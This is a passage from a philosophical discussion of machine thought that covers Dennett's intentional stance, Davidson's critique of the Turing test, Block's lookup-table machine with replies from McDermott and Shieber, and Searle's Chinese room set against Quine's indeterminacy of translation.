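The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who studied under Quine at Harvard, turned this kind of interpretation into a general method of prediction. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described treating something as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires. People do this with chess computers. Nobody can follow all the electrical events inside one, but a good player can often predict that it will move its queen out of danger.

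For Dennett, a thing really has beliefs if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. He imagined a contest between an ordinary human and a Martian who can calculate the movement of every particle. A woman answers the telephone, and the human hears her tell her husband to pick up some wine, since he is bringing his boss home for dinner. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction only after an enormous calculation, and can't understand how the human did it so easily. Dennett thought that a Martian who never saw people as having beliefs would miss a real pattern.

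Dennett gave belief a better standing than Quine, who left beliefs out of his final description of the world. They could still agree that a robot and a villager should be judged in the same way, since Quine's description leaves out the villager's beliefs as well as the robot's.

An obvious objection is that the method attributes beliefs too easily. Dennett joked that we could treat a lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. He answered that we learn nothing new about the lectern this way, whereas we could hardly predict what people will do without mentioning their beliefs.

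Dennett also discussed a thermostat, which we can describe as believing that the room is too cold. But nothing about the thermostat ties it to rooms or heat, because someone could connect the same device to a water tank and use it to control the level. Suppose engineers then enable it to detect whether people are shivering, give it data about the local climate, and use it to order fuel. As they add more connections, its states could be about fewer and fewer other things. He saw no sharp point at which it would start to have real beliefs.

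A critic can reply that Dennett has explained when it is useful to say that something has beliefs, but not what it is to have them. This reply has some force for a machine whose behaviour we can predict just as easily in another way, but less for the robots in the valley. If attributing beliefs to the robots is the only practical way to deal with them, and it keeps working in situations that nobody prepared them for, the critic has to explain what more there is to the villagers' beliefs.

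### Davidson's objection to Turing

Davidson shared Quine's view that we find out what speakers mean by interpreting their behaviour. But in "Turing's Test", a 1990 essay reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*, he argued that Turing's test left out the most important part.

Suppose the field linguist were shut in a tent while a villager pushed written messages under the flap, so that the linguist never saw the villager and a rabbit together. After years of work, the linguist might know which messages usually follow which, and might even write replies that satisfy the villager. But the linguist could not learn from this that "gavagai" has anything to do with rabbits.

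A judge in the imitation game is in this position too, but doesn't notice because the messages are in English. When the machine types that there is a rabbit on the lawn, the judge assumes that it means by "rabbit" what the judge does, which is an untested translation. According to Davidson, the typed answers are evidence that the machine has mastered the language's syntax (how its expressions fit together), but they don't show whether it has a semantics (whether its words are about anything). To find that out, an interpreter has to see what in their shared surroundings causes the machine's responses.

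Davidson thought Turing's test inadequate "because it does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", not because it looks only at the outside of the machine. His objection therefore doesn't support the view that a machine needs an inner language. In "Representation and Interpretation", also from 1990, he argued that knowing a computer's program is like knowing the physiology of an animal's nerves, and that neither is enough by itself to show that the thing has thoughts. An inner code would have the same problem as the messages in the tent, because we would still need to know what it was about.

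Davidson also held that a speaker must have a history of dealings with other people and with things in the world. His best-known example comes from "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning reduces Davidson to his elements and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree in a swamp into an exact physical copy of him. The Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends, and seems to write philosophy. But Davidson denied that it could recognise his friends, since it had never met them, or that it meant anything by its words.

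### What Quine could answer

Quine has a good reply to the claim that a speaker needs a history. He took a language to be a set of present dispositions to speak and respond. He deliberately left out how people acquire them, since this varies from person to person and has little to do with whether they communicate. If a rabbit runs past the Swampman, he will say "rabbit". If he mistakes a hare for a rabbit, he will accept correction. A linguist who tested him would get the same results as with Davidson, so on Quine's view the Swampman speaks English as well as Davidson did.

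On this view, a speaker's history still matters as a cause of their dispositions and as evidence for them. Lightning is very unlikely to produce an English speaker, and Quine doubted that a machine could pass Turing's test largely because he doubted it could get the right dispositions without a human life. A long record of conversation is also the best evidence that somebody has those dispositions. These are reasons to expect a speaker to have a past, but they don't make having one part of what it is to speak.

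Davidson could answer that thought requires the concept of a mistake, which only creatures that communicate with others can have. But the Swampman is as ready as anyone to say "Oh, I was wrong, it's a hare", and a linguist can test for that today.

The Swampman's past seems to matter more when he talks about particular people. If he says that he misses his mother, he doesn't seem to mean any actual woman, because he has never had a mother. But this probably doesn't stop him from working out that a hare can't be in two fields at once. Kuczynski draws a similar distinction in *Davidson on Turing*. He accepts that some of our concepts depend on causal links to the things they are about, but denies that a machine without such links therefore can't think.

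Quine has to concede more about typed messages, because they exclude most of the checkpoints where people judge each other's words in a shared situation. He compared theoretical sentences to a cantilever, a beam fixed at only one end. Sentences about photons are far from observation, but they are supported by sentences about things people can see. A machine that only exchanges messages has no such support of its own. It lacks the dispositions that the linguist started with in the field.

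Quine can still accept that such messages show something. The linguist's test for "not" requires only sentences that the speaker accepts or rejects, as do the tests for "and" and "or". So given some way of recognising yes and no, even the linguist in the tent could in principle identify these words and then find out how well the villager reasons with them. On Quine's account, a judge who only types can therefore get good evidence that a machine handles logic as people do, but not that it is talking about rabbits.

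Quine could also point out that nobody's behaviour shows that "rabbit" refers to rabbits and not to stages of them. Davidson could not disagree, because, as Williams (2012) explains in *Davidson on reference*, he too held that there is no fact of the matter about what our words refer to. But this only excuses the machine from showing that its "rabbit" refers to rabbits and not to stages, which no person's behaviour could show either. Whichever a villager's "Gavagai" refers to, the villager still says it when rabbits are around, and a machine that has never been near a rabbit, or even a picture of one, can't be shown to do the same.

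The remedy is to change the test so that the judge and the machine can both see the rabbit. A screen could still hide the machine from the judge, as Turing intended, so that nobody marks it down for its looks.

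## Block's machine of stored conversations

Letting the judge and the machine see the same rabbit would partly meet Davidson's objection, but it would not address Ned Block's. In 1981 Block argued that no behaviour, however good or widely tested, is enough for intelligence, because a machine could get all of it from a list somebody had written in advance.

### How the machine works

A judge can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagined a team of programmers who list them all, throw out those in which the machine's side makes no sense, and store the rest. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds one that begins with the three lines so far and prints the fourth.

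In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block describes a version that is easier to picture. The programmers write down everything the judge might type first, with one good reply to each. Under each reply they write everything the judge might type next, with one reply to each, and so on until the hour is up. To keep the replies consistent, they imagine what Block's Aunt Bubbles would say if he sat her down at a teletype. Asked to explain general relativity, she tells the judge to ask her nephew, who is the professor. If the judge then types a row of x's and y's, she says her nephew warned her about weird messages.

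The machine talks as well as Aunt Bubbles but doesn't work anything out. If the judge asks for 17 times 24, it prints "408" because somebody stored that answer. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) that the machine also needs stored pauses. If it divided 40,803 by 203 as fast as it said hello, the judge could tell it wasn't a person, so the programmers have to store the timing of each reply along with the words.

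Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already published a sketch of such a device in 1956, which Shieber (2006) quotes in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* But Block worked out the idea in the most detail, and philosophers now often call the machine Blockhead.

### The size of the table

Suppose the judge may say any of 1,000 things at each of 20 turns. The programmers need 1,000 replies for the first turn, a million for the second and a billion for the third. For the twentieth they need 1,000^20, or 10^60. The Earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms, so storing those replies would take about ten billion Earths even at one atom per reply.

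A real judge could say far more than 1,000 things. Block started with an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, assumed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10^1,500 possible conversations. McDermott let the judge type up to 500 characters at a time and arrived at about 10^17,500 entries.

Block didn't think that this mattered, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, which a merely possible counterexample would refute. There can be no married bachelors even in a universe with different laws of physics, and if intelligence were just the ability to talk sensibly, there could be no unintelligent machine with that ability either. So his description of the machine only has to avoid contradicting itself. (Block did add that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case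 creatures the size of electrons could do the recording for us. His argument doesn't depend on them.)

### What the machine is meant to refute

Block strengthened the behavioral definition of thinking before attacking it. He first removed the judge from the definition, since judges are easy to fool. In a 1991 contest, five of the ten judges mistook a version of ELIZA for a human, though ELIZA is a simple program that picks out key words and turns people's remarks into questions. Block replaced the judge's verdict with a disposition to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say.

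He then changed "disposition" to "capacity", because a paralysed person and a clever person who wants to seem stupid aren't disposed to answer questions, but both have the capacity to. He ended up defining intelligence as "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any remarks. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people. He let the behaviourist assume that "sensible" could be defined without mentioning minds, though he thought this very doubtful.

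The machine has this capacity for an hour, but Block thought it clearly has no intelligence. He concluded that whether a reply is intelligent depends partly on how the speaker produces it, a view he called psychologism.

One might object that Block was giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He answered with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and holds his own against both. Jones waits for each grandmaster's move and plays it against the other. When we learn this, we stop thinking that Jones is a genius. We haven't changed what we mean by "genius", because we always allowed that a performance could mislead us about the performer.

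Block's machine also gives the critic who argues from inner language a description of something that responds like a thinker to every interruption but doesn't think. But the machine doesn't support the claim that thinking needs an inner language. It contains a vast number of English sentences and can use them only by matching one string of letters with another, so storing sentences isn't enough for thought.

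### Martians and prejudice

Dummett's example of a robot that knows its language, whatever its internal mechanisms, seems to conflict with Block's view. Block read Dummett as holding that a speaker's internal workings matter only so far as they affect what the speaker does or would do. Anyone who rejects this view may seem prejudiced against beings that are built differently.

Block replied that he had no such prejudice. To show this, he imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists from both planets then discover that Martians and humans think by quite different methods. The difference is like that between two reasoning machines built by separate teams of engineers, one that reasons directly in English and one that first translates everything into a logical notation. Block said that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from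 this that the Martians aren't intelligent.

Block agreed with Dummett that there can be many ways of being intelligent. He added only that at least one way of producing sensible talk, looking up every reply in a table, isn't intelligent. The example of the two engineering teams also counts against reading Block as a supporter of inner language, since he was ready to accept either kind of reasoner.

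He was less clear about what the table lacks. He said that its processing wasn't rich enough, and that the richness might have something to do with applying general principles to new problems, but he admitted that he couldn't say much more. He thought he didn't need to, because if a definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, we could reject it without having a better one. That is fair, but it leaves us with a verdict on one extreme case and no way to extend it to machines that store some things and work out others. Someone who holds the degree view would expect this, and would place the table at or near the bottom of the scale and other machines somewhere above it.

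### The people who wrote the table

Some of Block's readers accept that the table doesn't think but point out that its programmers did. If the machine makes a good pun, it is because one of the programmers thought of it. On this view, the judge is right that there is a mind behind the conversation but mistakenly places it in the machine.

Block said much the same, but denied that it holds for every program. A machine with general methods for solving problems, like Putnam's robot that learns, can come up with things its makers never thought of, and a chess program can beat the person who wrote it.

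McDermott turned the point into an objection. If an actor behind the screen answers the judge in the character of the aunt, that is cheating. It is still cheating, with a slight delay, if a huge troupe of actors records a reply to everything the judge might say next and the machine plays back the right one. The actors could work two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded replies for the entire hour before the judge sits down. McDermott could find no stage at which the cheating stops, so he would disqualify the finished table for the same reason as the first actor.

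Block answered that the actor behind the screen hears the questions, whereas nobody hears the questions that a judge puts to the table. This seems to be a real difference. The people who wrote the table might all have died before the judge was born, and nobody who reads Plato is having a conversation with him. But Block's argument survives even if McDermott is right about the cheating. Block needed only a machine that produces sensible replies without thinking, and a machine that we disqualify because it only relays other people's thoughts does exactly that.

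The reply does support a more modest inference, that a long and sensible conversation has thought somewhere in its history. Even this inference could fail, because, as Block remarked, the table could come into existence by a cosmic accident, without anyone writing it, and would be just as stupid. But such an unlikely accident is not a serious rival explanation of anything a machine says to us.

### Machines that would fit in the universe

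Nobody will ever build Block's machine, so it may seem unfair to use it as an objection to a practical test. McDermott quotes the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing never offered a definition of thinking. His claim that a machine thinks if it does well in the imitation game needed to be true only in the actual world.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated how long a conversation the machine could keep up if it had to obey the laws of physics. His figures assume 200 words of conversation a minute. Except in the first row, they also assume that the machine can store one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^-35 metres across, which is absurdly generous.

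| Size of the store | Longest conversation |
| --- | --- |
| A mile in radius, with a terabit in each cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |
| As big as the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| As big as the universe | 36.6 seconds |
| Ten times the radius of the universe | 37.2 seconds |

A bigger store helps so little because each extra second of talk multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. The largest stores are also too big to use, since a signal can't cross them in time. When Shieber allowed for this, the limit fell to about 27 seconds.

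These times are for speech, but Turing's judge types. The universe-sized store would cover about 120 words, which might take three minutes to type at an ordinary speed, still less than the five minutes in Turing's forecast.

Shieber also asked how much we can learn from a sample of conversations about the rest. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations. If we test it on 1,000 of them chosen at random, the chance that it replies sensibly in more than three quarters is about 1 in 10^27. But real judges don't choose at random. They say hello and ask about the weather, so a machine that stores many common exchanges would do better against them than the calculation suggests, at least until a judge said something unusual.

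Block suggested that programmers could save memory by combining a smaller table with some tricks. McDermott doubted that the result would still be a mindless table. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that." The pure table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. Storing the name and inserting it when it comes up again would take much less memory, but a machine that does this has begun to keep track of the conversation. To shrink 10^17,500 entries to a size that fits in a building, the programmers would need a great many such savings, and McDermott thought they would end up doing serious research in artificial intelligence.

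Block argued, correctly, that anyone who amends the definition to exclude machines with gigantic tables has accepted psychologism, because the amendment concerns how the machine produces its replies. Shieber accepted Block's logical point but drew a different conclusion. In a universe of limited size, a few minutes of conversation can show that a machine isn't working from a complete table. So intelligence may depend on what happens inside, as Block says, and conversation may still be good evidence of what happens inside.

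The calculation excludes only one kind of mindless machine. Block briefly described another, a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It doesn't need a bigger memory for a longer conversation. Block thought that when you do philosophy, this machine would only be calculating the paths of particles, not doing philosophy, but he conceded that he hadn't fully argued for this. It is much less clear that this machine is mindless than that the table is. When you work out 17 times 24, each step in you has a corresponding step in the computer, and it isn't obvious that this falls short of working out the answer.

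### When the hour is up

A table built for a one-hour conversation contains no replies for use after that hour, when a person could still answer. The table therefore doesn't have all of a person's dispositions, so one might try to avoid Block's argument by requiring a test with no fixed length.

Block pointed out that people have limits too. Few people could last through a ninety-year test, and nobody could pass a five-hundred-year one. If programmers made a table long enough for a human lifetime, the machine could keep up a conversation for as long as a person could.

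A better version of the objection compares why people and the machine stop talking. People stop because they get tired, run out of memory or die, and without those limits they could presumably go on forever. The machine stops because it has reached the end of its stored conversations. Block agreed that there is probably such a difference. But he said that describing it requires separating a person's ability to use language from their memory and motives, and a strict behaviourist can't appeal to such inner parts. The objection therefore works only for someone who already accepts that what happens inside matters.

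The table needs another restriction besides a fixed length. McDermott noted that the judges mustn't compare notes. In the Aunt Bubbles version, two judges who typed the same remarks would get the same replies with the same pauses, and they might well find that suspicious.

### From a mind to a table

McDermott's main argument is that the table might be intelligent. Suppose that scientists write a program that models the aunt's mind accurately, and that it thinks if anything does. The program repeatedly reads a message, reacts using its stored knowledge, and updates that knowledge. Programmers often speed up a repeated cycle like this by writing out the repetitions one after another, which is called loop unrolling. Since the conversation lasts only an hour, they could write out every cycle for every message the judge might send. McDermott showed that a series of such changes, none of which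 affects the program's replies, turns it into Block's table. He saw no plausible step at which a thinking program would stop thinking, so he held that we can't simply assume the table doesn't think.

This also lets us make the table without actors or programmers inventing the replies, which rules out the easy explanation that all the intelligence was theirs.

The weak point is that the program stops working out its replies during the conversation. At the start, it works out each reply after receiving the message, but by the end it only looks the reply up in a table. The work of producing that table may well have been thinking, but it was over before the judge arrived. A printed table of square roots doesn't calculate square roots, even if a calculating machine produced it. There needn't be an exact moment when the thinking stopped, though McDermott can ask for one. Each reply that the programmers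 compute in advance leaves the machine with a little less to do during the conversation, and on the degree view it can think a little less each time until it hardly thinks at all.

### What Quine can say

Quine treated behaviour as a symptom of thinking and looked to physiology for the deepest explanation of thinking, so he isn't Block's target. Aunt Bubbles and the table give the same replies for an hour, but the states that produce those replies have almost nothing in common. On Quine's view, the same replies can be symptoms of different states.

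He could say more exactly where they differ. When the aunt learns that the neighbour's rabbit bites, one change in her nervous system alters what she would say to hundreds of questions. The table contains no such state. It gives the right answers after the remark about the rabbit only because somebody wrote out hundreds of separate replies under that remark. An engineer would discover this by opening the machine and looking, so a behaviourist about evidence can take it into account.

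Quine might also have cared less than Block about a machine that is merely possible. Block's argument refutes a claim that is supposed to be true because of the concept of intelligence, and Quine had long argued that no sharp line separates such truths from truths of fact. He could treat "whatever talks sensibly for long enough is thinking" as a generalisation that we keep as long as it fits with everything else we believe. Block foresaw such a defence and answered that nobody had given any reason to expect such a principle to be useful in psychology. That is a fair complaint if the principle is meant as a scientific law, but people still rely on something like this principle whenever they talk to a stranger.

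The machine is more awkward for two of Quine's other views. He praised computers for their output, and that praise is weaker if the table's output is as good as the aunt's. He also didn't care how a speaker's dispositions arose. Block argued that a table could also list movements in response to everything a robot's cameras might detect, so the robot could pass Quine's checkpoints with real rabbits. Quine therefore seems committed to saying that this robot speaks English for as long as its table lasts. Perhaps it does, in the sense that a calculator adds without knowing what adding is.

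Block had a chance to put such questions to Quine when both took part in a panel for the video series Philosophy International's *In Conversation* (1994), with the philosophers Martin Davies and Paul Horwich, chaired by Rudolf Fara. A summary in CosmoLearning's *In Conversation* (1994) lists the topics of the 111-minute discussion, which include behaviourism, functionalism, neuroscience, consciousness, and whether one person's red might look like another's green. The summary doesn't give Quine's answers or mention the machine, so we can't tell from it how he would have replied.

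### Block on consciousness in 2026

Block has since turned to the different question of whether a computer that carried out the same computations as a brain could have experiences, such as the way red looks. He addresses it in a 2026 article, "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?", and discussed it that January on a podcast with the physicist Sean Carroll.

Block distinguishes a role from what realises it. Adding is a role, and gears and electronic circuits can both realise it. He thinks consciousness may depend on the realiser as well as the role. He thinks the mechanism matters rather than the material, so he doesn't insist on living tissue. Neurons made of different chemicals might do just as well if they worked in a similar way. He speculates that one relevant mechanism might be the way the brain turns electrical signals into chemical ones and back.

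*AI and Consciousness* lists Block among the theorists who regard conscious AI as a very distant prospect, if it is possible at all. On the podcast, though, he said that we have to extrapolate from ourselves and don't know whether to go by our computations or by the biology underneath them, so he would give each a probability of 50 per cent. He thought that if an AI developed a point of view without ever being trained on people's descriptions of their own, that would be some evidence of experience.

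Block's 1981 argument doesn't imply any of this, because it was about thought and reason. In that argument, the table doesn't think because it does the wrong kind of processing, and a computer that did the right kind would think, whatever it was made of. On the podcast, Block still allowed that a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning. But he said consciousness might be more like freezing, since a computer can do all the computations that describe how water freezes without producing any ice.

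## Searle's Chinese room and the first-person objection

Block's argument left room for a computer that thinks, as long as it does the right kind of processing. The American philosopher John Searle had already denied this in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a person could carry out every step and understand nothing.

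### Inside the room

Searle began with a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. If you read that a man got a burnt hamburger at a restaurant and stormed out without paying, you will say that he didn't eat it, although the story leaves this out. Schank's program could give answers like this because it had general information about restaurants. Some people concluded that it literally understood the stories. Searle called this kind of view strong AI.

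To test it, he imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to pass back. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the second batch is a story, that the third is a list of questions about it, or that he is passing back the answers. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories, whereas in Chinese he is only following rules for matching symbols.

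His argument comes to this:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program, whatever program it is.
3. The man understands no Chinese.
4. Therefore, running the right program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle supports the third premise by introspection. He writes that it "seems to me quite obvious" that he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. But the premise can be supported without introspection. Suppose someone passes in a note in Chinese saying the building is on fire. The man in the room looks up the symbols, passes back a suitable cry for help, and sits waiting for the next question. An observer who could see him would soon work out that he doesn't know Chinese.

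Introspection matters more when Searle extends his argument from the man to the computer. He says that the computer has nothing he doesn't have, and that he understands no Chinese, so the computer doesn't either. But he can look for understanding only in himself, and that isn't obviously the right place to look.

Searle's argument doesn't depend on the rules being crude, as the table is in Block's machine. The 2026 paper *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* notes that a questioner can ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers, so the rulebook must handle any such multiplication. To answer 17 times 24, the man may have to take the symbols through several steps before he writes the ones for 408. He has then done a multiplication without knowing it. Searle could accept this, since he said that his desk adding machine can calculate but has no intentionality, the feature of beliefs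 and desires that makes them about something. In response to Hauser's argument about Cal, the pocket calculator, Searle would grant that Cal calculates but deny that calculating is thinking.

Searle also accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English stories well, French ones less well, German ones even less, and Chinese ones not at all. His car and his adding machine, he said, "are not in that line of business." So pointing out that understanding comes in degrees doesn't answer him, because he can agree and still hold that every machine that merely runs a program understands nothing.

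### The systems reply

Most of the argument's problems are in its first two premises. Nobody thinks that a computer's processor understands anything by itself, and the man seems to be doing the processor's job. According to the systems reply, he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese.

Searle found it hard to believe that a man who doesn't understand Chinese could, together with some bits of paper, form a system that does. His main answer, though, was to have the man memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The man can then leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either.

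This doesn't follow. If a surgeon hid a tiny Chinese speaker in the man's skull, everything in her would also be in him, but he still wouldn't know Chinese. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) notes that many people have pointed out this difference between the man and the system.

Searle considered the suggestion that the man who has memorised the rules contains two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He replied that they aren't remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". But that describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols. If there were a second subject, we would have to ask it in Chinese what it knew, and it would presumably tell us that hamburgers contain beef. Searle would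 say that this answer proves nothing, because the dispute is about whether such answers show understanding. That is fair, but the man's answer doesn't prove anything about the second subject either.

Searle's stronger objection was that the reply begs the question. The only reason to believe in a second subject is that the system gives good answers in Chinese, and his example was meant to make us doubt that good answers are enough. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* similarly objects that people who credit the whole system with understanding can't say where in it the understanding is or how to measure it.

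Searle also thought that the reply would make minds too common. A stomach processes information at some level of description, so it would have to understand something too. He rejected the objection that a stomach takes in food and not information, because anybody could choose to treat the food as information. But a stomach is like the machine that prints random syllables. A manual that made sense of last week's digestion would fail on today's, while a manual for the room's Chinese would keep working.

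*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* treats the Chinese room as the task of explaining how a system could understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols doesn't. That seems about right, because Searle hasn't shown that the system lacks all understanding, and his critics haven't explained how it could have any.

### The robot reply

Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it could walk about, hammer nails and eat. Harnad similarly argued that symbols must at some point connect with something outside language. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, he compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

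Searle first pointed out that the robot reply concedes that thinking isn't only a matter of manipulating symbols. Then he imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of the ones he passes out move the arms, but he doesn't know this. He follows the same kind of rules as before and still understands nothing. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) sides with him, on the grounds that the camera only feeds in more symbols and the motors only turn symbols into movement.

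The first answer works against anyone who holds that a program is enough by itself. It doesn't work against Davidson, who had always required a connection with rabbits, or Quine, who never said that a program was enough.

The second answer has the same weakness as the one about memorising the rules. You can see a rabbit even though no cell in your brain can. Each cell receives signals from other cells and sends signals on. So the man's not knowing about the camera is no reason to think that the robot can't see.

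In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) says that in practice we credit people with understanding a sentence if we aren't surprised by when they use it or how they react to it. We test whether they understand a word by trying it in many different sentences. Quine calls understanding a "statistical effect" and sees no need for a sharp boundary between understanding and misunderstanding.

The man in the robot would fail this test if somebody opened the hatch and asked him in Chinese to pass the hammer, but the robot might keep passing the test for years. So by Quine's standard the robot understands Chinese and the man inside it doesn't, much as in the systems reply. The original room meets the standard less well because it never has to react to a hammer. Quine even wrote of people who share a language that "we are dissimilar machines similarly programmed." Searle would be unlikely to choose this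 comparison, but it makes the same point as the trimmed bushes.

### What a machine would need

Searle allowed that nonliving things could understand. He said that we are machines ourselves, and that something with a different chemistry, such as a Martian, might think too. Searle (2002), in *Consciousness and Language*, adds that we could in principle build a conscious brain from nonbiological materials. It would need the relevant causal powers of a real brain, just as an aeroplane needs no feathers but must share a bird's power to overcome gravity.

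Searle's comparison with aeroplanes is awkward for him. We can tell that an aeroplane has the right powers because it flies, but Searle says that behaving as if one understands isn't enough to show understanding, and he doesn't say what else to look for. A commentator in the journal that published *Minds, brains, and programs* asked how Searle would know that he had built a mind out of silicon. Searle would need some general account of what it had in common with our minds, and he had wanted to do without an account that general.

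Searle's argument about simulation is stronger. A computer simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything, and he thought that a simulation of thinking doesn't think either. But a simulated sum still gives the right total, so the argument depends on whether thinking is more like digesting or more like adding. Searle says it is like digesting because understanding is about something, which brings back the question of how he knows that his own words are about anything.

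Consciousness may be part of the answer. Grover Maxwell, another commentator, took "mental" in Searle's paper to mean states that there is something it is like to be in. He reported that Searle believed only conscious beings could have beliefs and desires but didn't know how to demonstrate it. If the Chinese room shows only a lack of conscious understanding of Chinese, someone who distinguishes thinking from consciousness can accept the result and still ask whether the system reasons.

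### Searle against Quine

Searle addressed Quine directly in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987). Quine studied meaning by starting with what stimulates a speaker's nerve endings and what the speaker is disposed to say in response, leaving out any thoughts or intentions in between. On this basis, he had argued that no fact makes "rabbit" a better translation of "gavagai" than "rabbit stage".

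Quine applied the thesis to English too. In *Pursuit of Truth* he explains that we could translate English into the unknown language with one manual and back into English with another. Some sentences would come back changed, but the result would fit everything that English speakers are disposed to say. So our behaviour does not determine whether our own word "rabbit" applies to rabbits or to stages of them.

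Searle agreed that this follows from Quine's assumptions, and took it to refute them:

1. If there is no more to meaning than dispositions to respond to stimuli, there is no fact about whether you mean rabbits or rabbit stages by "rabbit".
2. You know that you mean rabbits, so there is such a fact.
3. Therefore, there is more to meaning than dispositions to respond to stimuli.

He supported this with two further points. The first is that if the thesis were true, nobody could understand it, because to be surprised that "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" are equally good translations, you must already know that they mean different things.

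Searle's second argument concerns Quine's comparison of meaning to motion, which exists only relative to a frame of reference. *Objections to Quine and Davidson* (2020), a set of lecture notes, recounts Searle's example of two Frenchmen translating an English speaker's remark that there is a rabbit over there. Henri's translation mentions a stage of a rabbit, and Pierre's mentions a part of one. Searle thought both were simply wrong. Once you have chosen a frame of reference, there is no further question of how fast a car is really going, but Searle thought there was still a question of what the English speaker meant.

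The lecture notes rightly call this example facile. We hear Henri's translation as wrong because we already translate French in the usual way, in which "stade" means "stage". For Quine's purposes, Henri would need a whole translation manual, in which odd choices elsewhere made up for this one.

### Meaning known from within

Searle's argument gives the critic of thinking machines a much better version of the argument from inner language. On his view, the machine lacks meaning, rather than inner speech or an inner code. He holds that each of us knows meaning from within and that no behaviour can supply it.

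The Chinese room and the attack on Quine both rely on what you know about meaning from your own case. If you were the man in the room, you could find no meaning in the squiggles, but you know what you mean by "rabbit" without having to look for it. A machine that says "rabbit" whenever you would might understand the word no better than the man understands his squiggles.

But the man in the room means nothing by his symbols, while Searle's argument against Quine concerns the difference between meaning rabbits and meaning rabbit stages. Quine can recognise the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing, because somebody who means nothing by "rabbit" will sooner or later behave oddly around rabbits. He denies only that there is a fact about whether you mean rabbits or rabbit stages. Even if Searle is right that there is such a fact, this doesn't show that a robot that hunts rabbits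 and talks about them means nothing.

### Quine's answer

Quine can best answer the objection by pointing to how we learn to talk about meaning. Pagin (1995) quotes the opening of *Word and Object*, where Quine calls language "a social art" that we acquire entirely from publicly available cues. We learn to say "I mean rabbits" from such cues, just as we learn "rabbit", because the people who taught us the word "mean" couldn't see into our heads.

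Suppose a villager tells the linguists in the local language, "By 'gavagai' I mean gavagais." One linguist translates the last word as "rabbits" and the other as "rabbit stages". The statement is true under both translation manuals, so it doesn't help the linguists choose between them. The same problem arises if you say, "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits, not rabbit stages." A perverse translator would reinterpret "rabbit stages" along with "rabbits", and your sentence would still be true. Saying it silently makes no difference. Neither does picturing a rabbit, because a picture of a rabbit is equally a picture of a rabbit stage.

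Quine thought that in practice we stop asking what our words refer to by taking our own language at face value. We translate each word as itself, so "rabbit" refers to rabbits, "whatever they *are*". Nobody could disagree with that, but it settles nothing further, since the villager could likewise say that "gavagai" refers to gavagais.

Searle objected that a behaviourist can't appeal to the face value of words, because on the behaviourist's own view "the mother tongue is the mother of indeterminacy", and a face value that goes beyond behaviour is counterfeit. Gregory, in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, replies that Searle can call it "counterfeit" only if a genuine one exists, which is the point at issue. In Gregory's example, when a fellow hunter asks him for a couple of rabbits, he throws his spear without asking whether rabbit stages would do. Gregory suggests that when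 Searle looks inward, he finds only this readiness to use his own language without translating it into anything else.

That also deals with the complaint that nobody could understand Quine's thesis if it were true. The difference between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" in English shows in what people say. We would say that a hutch contains one rabbit, but a great many rabbit stages over an afternoon. You can know all this, and find the thesis surprising, even if no further fact rules out a perverse translation of everything you say.

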